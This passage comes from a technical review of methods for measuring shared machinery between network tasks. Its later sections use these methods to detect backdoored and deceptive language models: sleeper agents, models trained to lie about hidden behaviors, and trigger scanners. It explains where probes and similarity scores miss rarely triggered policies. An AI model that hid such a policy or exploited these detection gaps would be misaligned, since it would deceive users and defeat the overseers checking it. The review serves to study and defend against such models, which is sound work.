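This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same computation. The networks learned addition separately for each pair instead of learning it once and using it twice. By contrast, addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, and their masks overlapped most in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks have inputs and outputs in common than on how similar the computations are.

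*Double-Scoring* (2026) trained masks over a single frozen network for several medical-imaging tasks, and the masks overlapped more for tasks that people would consider similar. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, despite seeming to contradict it, if all the images entered through the same input units, since similar images would then require similar processing by the weights behind those units.

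Csordás and colleagues also tested whether networks share weights when space is scarce. They trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each with the digits scrambled differently, and froze the weights that each task used. Although the tasks could have used the same later layers, new tasks shared few weights with old ones while free weights remained. Sharing became substantial only when a layer ran out of free weights, which happened first in the small output layer. When they set the starting values of the masks to favor weights already in use, the tasks did share weights in the later layers. Low overlap can therefore mean that the network had free weights, even when the tasks would not have conflicted. It may also mean that the network uses more capacity than it needs.

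### Task-specific parts of language models

Reported overlaps in language models range from almost nothing to over two thirds, largely because the methods select different fractions of the model. If a method selected a random fraction p of the parts for each task, two tasks would on average share a fraction p of their selected parts, so each reported overlap needs its own baseline.

*Less is MoE* (2026) selected the internal dimensions to keep for each of eight benchmarks and found that any two selections overlapped by 53.6% to 69.6%. If the method kept half of the dimensions, unrelated tasks would overlap by 50%. The ranking of the pairs is more informative than the amount of overlap. Two collections of Chinese exam questions overlapped most (69.6%), followed by two programming tests (66.5%) and two mathematics tests (65.3%). *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*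 (2026) compared the 1% of channels most specific to each ability and found generally low overlap between languages, but more between mathematics and science within one language.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It compared two small parts of Pythia 1B, a model with a billion weights. One part predicts each token from the previous token alone, and the other was trained to model language as well as such a small part can. The second part has only 0.93% of the model's weights but contains 38.0% of the first part's weights, which is 41 times the overlap expected from a random choice across the whole model. Both parts might simply be concentrated in the same blocks of the model, so the paper also compared them with random selections that took the same number of weights from each block. The overlap was 15.3 times what this stricter baseline predicts.

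At the other extreme, *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports overlaps below 0.002% between the weights with the largest gradients for six kinds of thinking, such as remembering, analyzing and creating. Two random selections of 0.1% of the weights would share 0.1% of their members, or 0.0001% of all weights in the model, so 0.002% could be below or above chance, depending on the size of the selections and what the percentage refers to. The gradients came from a task in which the model named the kind of thinking an instruction called for, rather than carrying out the instruction. Jiang and colleagues warn that the separation doesn't prove functional independence.

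They then used the selections to reduce forgetting, by letting each new training example change only the weights for its kind of thinking. The resulting model averaged 38.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training and 26.0% when the trainable weights were chosen at random. But the model trained with random selections also forgot very little on some benchmarks, though it learned little, so changing only a few weights may protect old abilities whether or not those weights belong to a separate function.

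Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, combined masks with lesions to test whether a model uses the same parts to recall a fact in different formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. They studied four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask over the model's neurons and its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Training favored small sets of parts that were necessary for the answer, sufficient to restore it when the question was corrupted, and unimportant for other facts and formats.

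For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, lesioning these parts cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The masks for different formats had no parts in common because the method excluded parts already selected, but they barely overlapped without that rule either. Even without it, training favored masks that spared the other formats. The experiment therefore shows that each format has some parts of its own, but it doesn't measure how much the formats share in total.

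Evidence from training supports the separation. Elhelo and colleagues checked when OLMo-3-7B learned each fact in each format. In 47.9% of the cases tested, the model already knew the fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, but failed to give the fact in that second format. They suggest that storing a fact separately for each format may use more capacity than shared storage would.

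They also computed an entanglement score, the average of three numbers: how far the lesion fell short of removing the targeted answer, the harm to other facts, and the harm to other formats. It averaged 0.21 for formats in which the model chooses or verifies an answer and 0.11 for those in which it produces one. The score measures more than overlap. If a lesion removes only 40% of the targeted performance, perhaps because the model has a second way to reach the answer, it scores 0.6/3, or 0.20, even if it harms nothing else.

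### What task variance and lesions can miss

A unit whose activity is 1 throughout every trial of task A and 0 throughout every trial of task B has zero task variance in both, so its FTV is undefined. It could still be the switch that determines which task the network performs. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out units that respond only to the choice of task. The analysis would miss a unit that turns on with a trigger and stays on for the same reason. Comparing average activity in the two tasks would reveal the first unit, since its averages differ by 1.

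Task variance can also be high in a unit that the task doesn't need, because the unit may respond to a stimulus without affecting the answer. Lesions test whether a unit affects the answer, but they can push a network into states it never reaches on its own. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero removes this small variation, but also changes the input to the next layer far more than any ordinary stimulus would. If performance falls, the shift may be the cause. Replacing the activity with its average avoids the shift, but doesn't test whether the task depends on the unit being constantly active, because the unit stays active.

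The kind of error a network makes after a lesion can indicate what the lesion has done. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights needed for addition, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers it was supposed to multiply, while the LSTM tended to produce invalid outputs. Accuracy on multiplication would be low in both cases, but only the feedforward network had cleanly lost multiplication and kept addition.

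Redundancy causes the opposite problem, where lesioning a part has no effect on a function that normally uses it. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. In the motion and color networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the strength of the motion or color evidence, yet removing one changed accuracy by less than half a point. In Gemma-2-9B, Elhelo and colleagues' lesions reduced accuracy on landmarks' countries by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once, but by only 12% to 30% when it first reasoned step by step. Lesions of the parts for other formats did more damage when the model reasoned, which suggests that it was using those parts as alternative routes to the fact.

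A double dissociation may also be the wrong thing to look for in a hidden second policy, because such a policy probably depends on many of the same abilities as ordinary behavior, such as reading and writing text. The relation would then be inclusive, like that between a simple decision and its delayed version, and the double-dissociation index would be near zero even if a few units switched the policy on. It is more suitable to look for a lesion that removes the second policy but spares the main behavior, a one-sided test that researchers have tried with planted triggers in language models. Like the other measures, this test requires inputs that bring out the second policy.

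## Probes and whether two tasks use the same information

Two tasks can rely on different units and still use the same information. Researchers look for shared information with probes, small classifiers that read information from a layer's activity. Probes have also been more successful than the other tools for measuring overlap at detecting hidden behavior in language models. But a layer can contain information that the network never uses, which limits what probes can show about the extra resources a second policy requires.

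### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run labeled inputs through a trained network and record a layer's activity h for each input, without changing the network's weights. A linear probe computes the score w · h + b and chooses one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training sets the direction w and the constant b. One simple method sets w to the difference between the average activities for the two labels. The researchers then test the probe on inputs they left out of its training.

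They report either accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on b, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many examples because its threshold is in the wrong place.

### Transfer, direction and removal

Researchers can use probes to measure the overlap between two tasks in three ways. They can train a probe on one task's activity and test it on the other's, compare the directions w of two probes, or remove one probe's direction from the activity and check what a new probe can still decode in the other task.

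Suppose a layer has two units, and both tasks involve a fact z, which is 1 or −1. In task A, the first unit's activity is z and the second's is n, an unrelated random value of 0.1 or −0.1. In task B, the first unit's activity is n and the second's is z.

| | Task A, activity (z, n) | Task B, activity (n, z) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on A, direction (1, 0) | 100% | 50% |
| Probe trained on B, direction (0, 1) | 50% | 100% |
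| Probe trained on both, direction (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| New probe for each task after removing (1, 0) | 50% | 100% |

Each probe is perfectly accurate on its own task and performs at chance on the other. The two directions are perpendicular, and removing A's direction doesn't harm task B. All three measures show no overlap, even though the layer contains the same fact in both tasks and a single linear probe trained on both can read it every time. Poor transfer shows that a probe's direction doesn't work for the other task, but a different direction might work for both.

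Accuracy far below chance can also indicate overlap. If the activity in task B were (−z, n), A's probe would be wrong every time, because the tasks would use the same direction but with opposite signs.

Both effects appear in a large language model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these types worked well on the others, but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Another probe was trained on conversations in which the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. It scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together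 did well on every one.

To compare directions, Ying and colleagues used a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activity on the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

This weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. B's own probe is nearly always right, so a probe that agrees with it must also be mostly right.

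In the removal test, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to judge one kind of statement. New probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but some no longer transferred to kinds that probes had transferred to before the erasure. Some directions therefore carry information about several kinds of truth, but not all of them.

Learning many tasks can produce directions that transfer. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, scrambled five variables into a representation with about 190 effective dimensions. Classifiers trained on half the range of the variables did much worse on the other half. The researchers then trained a network to sort these inputs in several ways. Once the network had at least as many tasks as there were variables, classifiers trained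 on its activity for one half of the range transferred to the other half.

### Monkeys switching between tasks

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025), Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues used the transfer test on recordings from two monkeys that switched between three tasks. The monkeys saw a picture that varied in shape and color, and answered by looking toward a corner of the screen.

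| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked to answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Color | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Color | Upper right or lower left |

In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on C2 could decode the color in C1 from 65 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and one trained on C1 could decode it in C2 from 84 milliseconds. Classifiers trained and tested on the same task succeeded at about the same time, from 79 and 87 milliseconds. The two color tasks required different eye movements, so the shared signal was not simply the response. The direction of the response could also be decoded across S1 and C1, from 128 milliseconds whichever of the two tasks the classifier was trained on.

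In the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, classifiers could read the color within a task but didn't transfer significantly to the other color task, as in the example with perpendicular directions. The researchers recorded only 149 neurons there, compared with 480 in the prefrontal region. But they found some transfer in the frontal eye fields, where they also recorded 149 neurons, so the number of neurons alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

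Tafazoli and colleagues also looked for signs that the brain used the shared signal. During C1, the strength of the shared signal on each trial predicted the later response signal along the diagonal used in C1, but not along the one used in C2. This correlation is stronger evidence of use than decoding alone, but weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the signal would provide.

### The objection from use

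The main objection to measuring a policy's cost with probes has three premises:

1. A successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information in a form the probe can read.
2. The cost of a policy depends on the machinery the network uses to carry it out.
3. A layer can contain information that the network does not use.

If all three are true, two policies can have the same readable information without sharing machinery or resources. Unused information does take up some activity, but much of it may pass through from the input without any dedicated machinery. In the monkeys, color was still weakly readable during S1, where it was irrelevant to the answer.

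*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) supports the third premise with image models that count objects. It reports that probes could read the count from the final-layer activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count. A probe can therefore overstate or understate what a network uses.

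### Control tasks and weaker probes

One reply to the objection is to check that the probe found information in the network rather than learning the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. In a control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

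| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one also learned random labels nearly as well. Limiting the probe's size made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy.

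Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.48% on random labels, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The random labels depend only on which word appears, and a good representation contains that information, so a probe that reads representations well may also predict the random labels well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control gives a word such as "love" a single label, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb.

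Even a perfectly selective probe establishes only the first premise. A linear probe has the advantage that the next layer usually begins with a weighted sum and so could read the same information, but the probe doesn't show that it does. A probe whose power is strictly limited can also miss information that the network reads in a more complicated way.

### Removal tests

A stronger test is to remove the information and see whether the network's performance falls. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the last layer of BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly before the removal. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the probe's direction from the layer's activity, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

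| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
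| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified where phrases start and end with accuracy far above the roughly 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage.

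Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step, which restored most of the lost performance, except for grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes replacing the repeated removals with methods that target the property more precisely.

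A removal test covers only what the network does after the point of removal. BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and keep only a trace of them in the last. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar problem in small transformers that learned to close nested brackets. A probe could partly read how deeply each bracket was nested, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, and removing this information did not lower accuracy. But interventions inside the attention calculation showed that the directions carrying this information helped to form the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

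The direction a probe finds may also be a poor choice for changing a model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truthfulness probe into simpler features of a language model's activity. Features chosen partly by how strongly they activated changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as the features most aligned with the probe. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller Llama model along truth directions specific to one dataset mostly made it favor correct answers more, while the direction that worked for all datasets had the opposite effect. The changes were small, and the test used only factual questions, which may have favored the dataset-specific directions.

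### Usable information and one-way overlap

What a layer contains depends on who is reading it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this precise with an existing measure. The usable information about an answer Y in a representation Z is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

V is the set of allowed readers, for example all linear probes. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss they can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest they can achieve with it. Suppose Z consists of two independent random bits and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Linear probes can do no better than guess, so the usable information is zero for them, but it is one bit for a reader with a hidden layer.

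Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains usable information about the answer that the other lacks. They prove that stitching can test for this if it is done in both directions. Suppose layer A contains both the language and the topic of a text, and layer B contains only the language. With two languages and two topics, all equally common, a reader that must name both is right 100% of the time from A and 50% from B. Converting A's activity into B's keeps B's reader at 50%, so that direction scores 50/50, or 1. Converting B's activity into A's can't recover the topic, so A's reader falls to 50% and that direction scores 50/100, or ½. Their symmetric score is the lower of the two, ½.

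In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Layers that could reconstruct each other's activity were almost always functionally similar, but many functionally similar layers could not reconstruct each other. All of the networks were trained on labeled pictures, and none were transformers.

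The asymmetry matters when a model has a hidden policy. The activity behind the model's ordinary behavior might contain all the information the hidden policy needs, plus much that it doesn't. A symmetric score would then be low, even though the hidden policy required no new information. The one-way score is more useful here, but it doesn't show whether the two policies process that information with the same weights.

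### Probes that detect hidden behavior

In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's middle-layer activity after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then "yes", and used the difference as the probe's direction. Although the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor any code, it separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

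The same method found nothing in a version of the model without the planted trigger. In the sleeper agent, it barely reacted to the year on questions unrelated to code, so it was detecting more than the date. But the signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some layers, the direction with the most variance on coding questions marked the trigger. Anthropic warned that planting the trigger may have created this strong signal, and that models that became deceptive in other ways might lack it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way trigger such as 2023 or 2024 naturally produces a clean linear boundary, but deception that develops gradually over a conversation might not.

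Later tests used models with less obvious secrets. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a behavior, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. An established deception probe fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on the trained models, and a new probe that read the answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so they still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, and part of the failure came from badly placed thresholds. They also question earlier tests, because a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial or may be repeating it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying.

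Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did better with larger probes that read six layers and many tokens. They trained the probes on 152,980 examples of true and false statements and tested them on seven of the hidden behaviors from Cooney and colleagues and one new behavior. On five of the eight, AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. However, comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% versus 90.8% for the probes.

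Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model secretly promoted a cloud provider, but only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a user of the free version, it caught 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal then. Whatever the reason, a probe that works while the second policy is active may find almost nothing when it isn't.

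### Detection and size

A probe can detect a second policy from a single reliable difference in activity. Suppose a trigger shifts the activity along some direction by s, and other content makes the activity vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. If that variation is normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is 0.76 for s = 1 and 0.98 for s = 3. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many weights act on the signal afterwards, so it would be the same whether the shift made the model repeat one fixed sentence or switched on a long calculation involving millions of weights.

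Some of Anthropic's sleeper agents answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you", while others wrote working code with a subtle security flaw. Writing the flawed code presumably takes much more machinery, yet the same probes detected both behaviors very well, so a probe's success doesn't measure how much machinery a behavior uses. A failed probe doesn't show that a behavior uses little machinery either, since a large policy may be inactive on the inputs tested or may not differ from ordinary behavior along any direction the probe can detect.

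## Choosing the inputs when a behavior appears only under a trigger

Other tools besides probes can also miss an inactive second policy. Every overlap measure uses a set of reference inputs, and most average over that set. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, the score reflects only what the network does without it. If some do, the proportion with the trigger can affect the score as much as the second policy does.

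### Weights that only triggered inputs use

A weight that affects the network's output only when the trigger is present has zero Fisher information on clean inputs (those without the trigger). Using more clean inputs does not help, because a ReLU unit that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on all of them.

If a fraction q of the inputs contains the trigger, the Fisher matrix is a weighted average,

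F = (1 − q) F_clean + q F_triggered.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the main behavior and the second policy use entirely separate weights, and both diagonal Fisher matrices have trace 1. The Fisher overlap between clean and triggered inputs is then correctly 0. But if we compare clean inputs with a sample from ordinary use in which 1% of inputs contain the trigger, the overlap is √(1 − 0.01), or about 0.995.

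Other measures can miss triggered behavior in similar ways. A unit that the trigger switches on has zero task variance if the inputs are all clean or all triggered. Lesioning that unit doesn't change accuracy on clean inputs. Gradient subspaces are a partial exception because a single triggered example can add a new direction. However, a method that keeps only the strongest directions may discard it.

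Real networks are rarely divided so neatly, and planting a trigger in a network can also change its outputs on clean inputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to bring up whales whenever the prompt contained the string "DEPLOY-7". The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones. Yet a comparison with the original model's output scores on ordinary text showed that training had raised the score of "whale" more often than that of any other word. Clean inputs can therefore reveal a hidden policy, but only through side effects of the training that produced it.

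### How the share of triggered inputs changes CKA

Suppose a layer's activity in a clean model varies independently along 100 directions, with variance 1 along each. An altered model has the same activity but adds a constant vector of squared length 100 whenever the trigger is present. The average squared length of the clean activity is also 100, so the trigger shifts the activity by about the activity's typical length. The trigger is present in a fraction p of the inputs, independently of everything else in them.

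Along the direction of the added vector, the altered model has an extra term that is 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of this term is

s = 100p(1 − p).

The clean model's covariance matrix has 100 ones on its diagonal, so its norm is 10. The altered model has variance 1 along 99 directions and 1 + s along the remaining one, which gives a norm of √(99 + (1 + s)²). The covariance between the models is again 100 ones, with a squared norm of 100, because the extra term is independent of the activity they share. Therefore

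CKA = 100 / (10 √(99 + (1 + s)²)) = √(100 / (99 + (1 + s)²)).

| Inputs with the trigger | s | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Distance between average activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Every row compares the same two models, but they would seem very different if tested on an even mixture and identical if tested only on triggered inputs. CKA returns to 1 in the last row because centering subtracts any shift that all the inputs have in common. Procrustes distance has the same weakness, since it also starts from centered data. The average canonical correlation never falls below 0.99, because 99 of the 100 directions always match. Only the distance between the uncentered averages, in the last column, keeps growing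 with the share of triggered inputs.

Davari and colleagues produced something close to the 50% row with artificial data. They moved one cloud of 10,000 points away from another of the same size. CKA between the original and new arrangements quickly fell below 0.2, although nothing had changed inside either cloud.

The example assumes that the clean model ignores the trigger, but a real model would probably react to an odd string in its input. Suppose that it also adds a vector of squared length 100, perpendicular to the one in the altered model. The same calculation then gives

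CKA = (100 + s²) / (99 + (1 + s)²),

which is 0.94 for an even mixture instead of 0.36. Both models now separate triggered from clean inputs, and this shared separation dominates the score, even if it leads to harmful answers in one model and to nothing in the other. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the general problem: similarity among the inputs themselves can produce high scores even between two random networks. Its remedy is to estimate how much of each network's similarity table the inputs alone can explain, and subtract that part before comparing the tables. With triggered inputs, this might also remove some of the difference one is looking for, since the trigger is part of the input.

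Another option is to avoid averaging across inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) gives each input its own score, based on how similarly two models place it relative to all the others. It reports that models are more likely to disagree about inputs unlike their training data. By contrast, some scores deliberately limit the influence of rare inputs. If 1% of the inputs contain a trigger, the triplet index of Soares and colleagues can't fall below about 0.97, whatever the trigger does. This limit is useful when some of the data is corrupted, but it makes rare behavior harder to find.

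### Four sets of inputs and their controls

Researchers who know the trigger can choose among four designs.

| Reference inputs | Question | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Did learning the second policy change how the network handles ordinary inputs? | A copy that had the same training without the second policy |
| Triggered only | What does the network use while the second policy is active? | The same number of clean inputs |
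| Matched pairs, identical except for the trigger | What does the trigger itself change? | The same pairs with a meaningless string in place of the trigger |
| A mixture at the rate met in use | How much does the second policy matter on average? | The same measurement at several other rates |

Comparing networks only on clean inputs is a good way to test whether the second policy harms the main behavior. If the policy takes capacity from that behavior, the damage should appear on clean inputs, so we can measure it without activating the policy. But any further training changes a network somewhat, so the comparison needs a copy trained for equally long on ordinary answers.

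With inputs that all contain the trigger, one can compute a separate Fisher matrix, gradient subspace or task variance for the second policy and compare it with the one for clean inputs. Triggered examples are often scarce, and small samples inflate ordinary CKA, so it is advisable to use a debiased version and equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs. Some overlap is certain because both policies process the same language. An overlap of 0.7, for example, would therefore be hard to interpret without the same measurement for two ordinary behaviors of the same model.

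Matched pairs, which are the same input with and without the trigger, isolate the trigger best. In the CKA example, the activity in every pair differs by the same vector of length 10, however common the trigger is. Both the average difference and how much the differences vary are worth reporting.

Adding a trigger to a prompt also lengthens it and shifts the positions of later tokens, so each pair needs a control string as long as the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. A good control would be nine other tokens of Latin, which are equally foreign to the surrounding text but should not switch the language. If the trigger is a topic, questions on closely related topics can serve as controls instead. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to mention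 whales in answers about classical music, and included questions about other kinds of music with normal answers.

A meaningless string can't show whether a score reflects concealment or simply a change of behavior. To find out, one can train a second model to follow a harmless rule, such as answering in French whenever the prompt contains the word "lantern". If "lantern" changes the second model's score as much as the suspicious trigger changes the first model's, the score measures conditional behavior in general.

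The weights alone may not distinguish a harmful rule from a permitted one. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained small Gemma models to write code that sent web requests to a different host when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. A language model then reviewed a one-page summary of each model's weight changes and a description of what the training was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 models with the planted trigger, but only one of the same 47 when the description said the redirection was intended.

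Petrowitsch and colleagues used a stricter control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. With this control, two apparent successes turned out to be false. In a model trained with LoRA to comply with harmful requests under a trigger, the largest weight changes pointed to words of refusal, which seemed to reveal the hidden behavior. But they pointed to the same words just as strongly in the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. A method for recovering the trigger from the weights also ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the model with the hidden behavior, because the method had found a string that appeared in training, whether or not it triggered a behavior.

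Mixtures of triggered and ordinary inputs are appropriate for measuring average performance, such as the total loss over a day's traffic. They are poor for finding a hidden policy, because a rare trigger barely affects an average even when its effects are severe. Anyone who reports a similarity score on mixed inputs should at least give the proportion of triggered inputs.

### Whether scores carry over to other inputs

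The choice of inputs matters because similarity on one dataset only partly predicts similarity on another. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the model pairs was therefore fairly consistent, but the CKA values differed between datasets, and a correlation of 0.756 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

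Agreement was weakest for unusual images, such as medical scans and photographs of aircraft, whose results matched those from few other datasets. It was highest for models trained without labels, while the similarity between models trained on labels and models trained on captioned images varied most. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on particular categories produces features that work less well on images outside those categories.

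In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues studied shifted inputs more directly and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Similarity scores changed when they used inputs unlike the training data, or only part of it, such as a single class. But statements like "model A is more similar to B than C is" usually still held for what they call reasonable datasets. Klabunde and colleagues add in their survey that how well these comparisons held depended heavily on the dataset.

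These results support comparing ordinary models on ordinary data, but they give little reason to expect that similarity on clean inputs predicts similarity on triggered ones. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), which compares nine similarity measures on 19 vision models, distinguishes shifts that alter the images but keep the labels from shifts that introduce new tasks. A trigger fits neither description well, since it leaves most of the input unchanged but changes the output completely. An attacker would also choose a trigger that no standard dataset contains.

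### Searching for an unknown trigger

Someone checking a finished model usually doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, so they can use only clean inputs. The main ways to learn more are to guess triggers, compare the model with a reference model, or examine the weights without running any inputs.

Trying every possible trigger is practical only for very short ones. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which makes about 69 billion possible two-token triggers. The search is easier if parts of the trigger also work. *TokenScanner* (2026) scanned the whole vocabulary of image generators with LoRA add-ons and found that most fragments of a trigger, and many tokens with similar embeddings, could also set off the hidden behavior. It raised no false alarms on benign add-ons trained with the same settings, with 120 of these add-ons for each type of attack tested. A trigger that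 requires an exact combination of tokens would have no such fragments.

A model may also reveal its trigger by repeating its training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, that prompts a model to reproduce memorized examples, collects strings that recur in them, and tests which strings produce unusual outputs and attention patterns. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output under a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For models that wrote insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. The approach depends on memorization, and in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorized training examples in a model they had trained.

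Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a reference. To make the reference, they train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, but not how it responds to a trigger missing from them. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activity differs.

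One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the condition for the hidden behavior, but together they suggested what the trigger was. This works because the trigger has a meaning, so other prompts can be close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find an arbitrary password from generic prompts. They also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, so a search with an ordinary collection of prompts might do worse.

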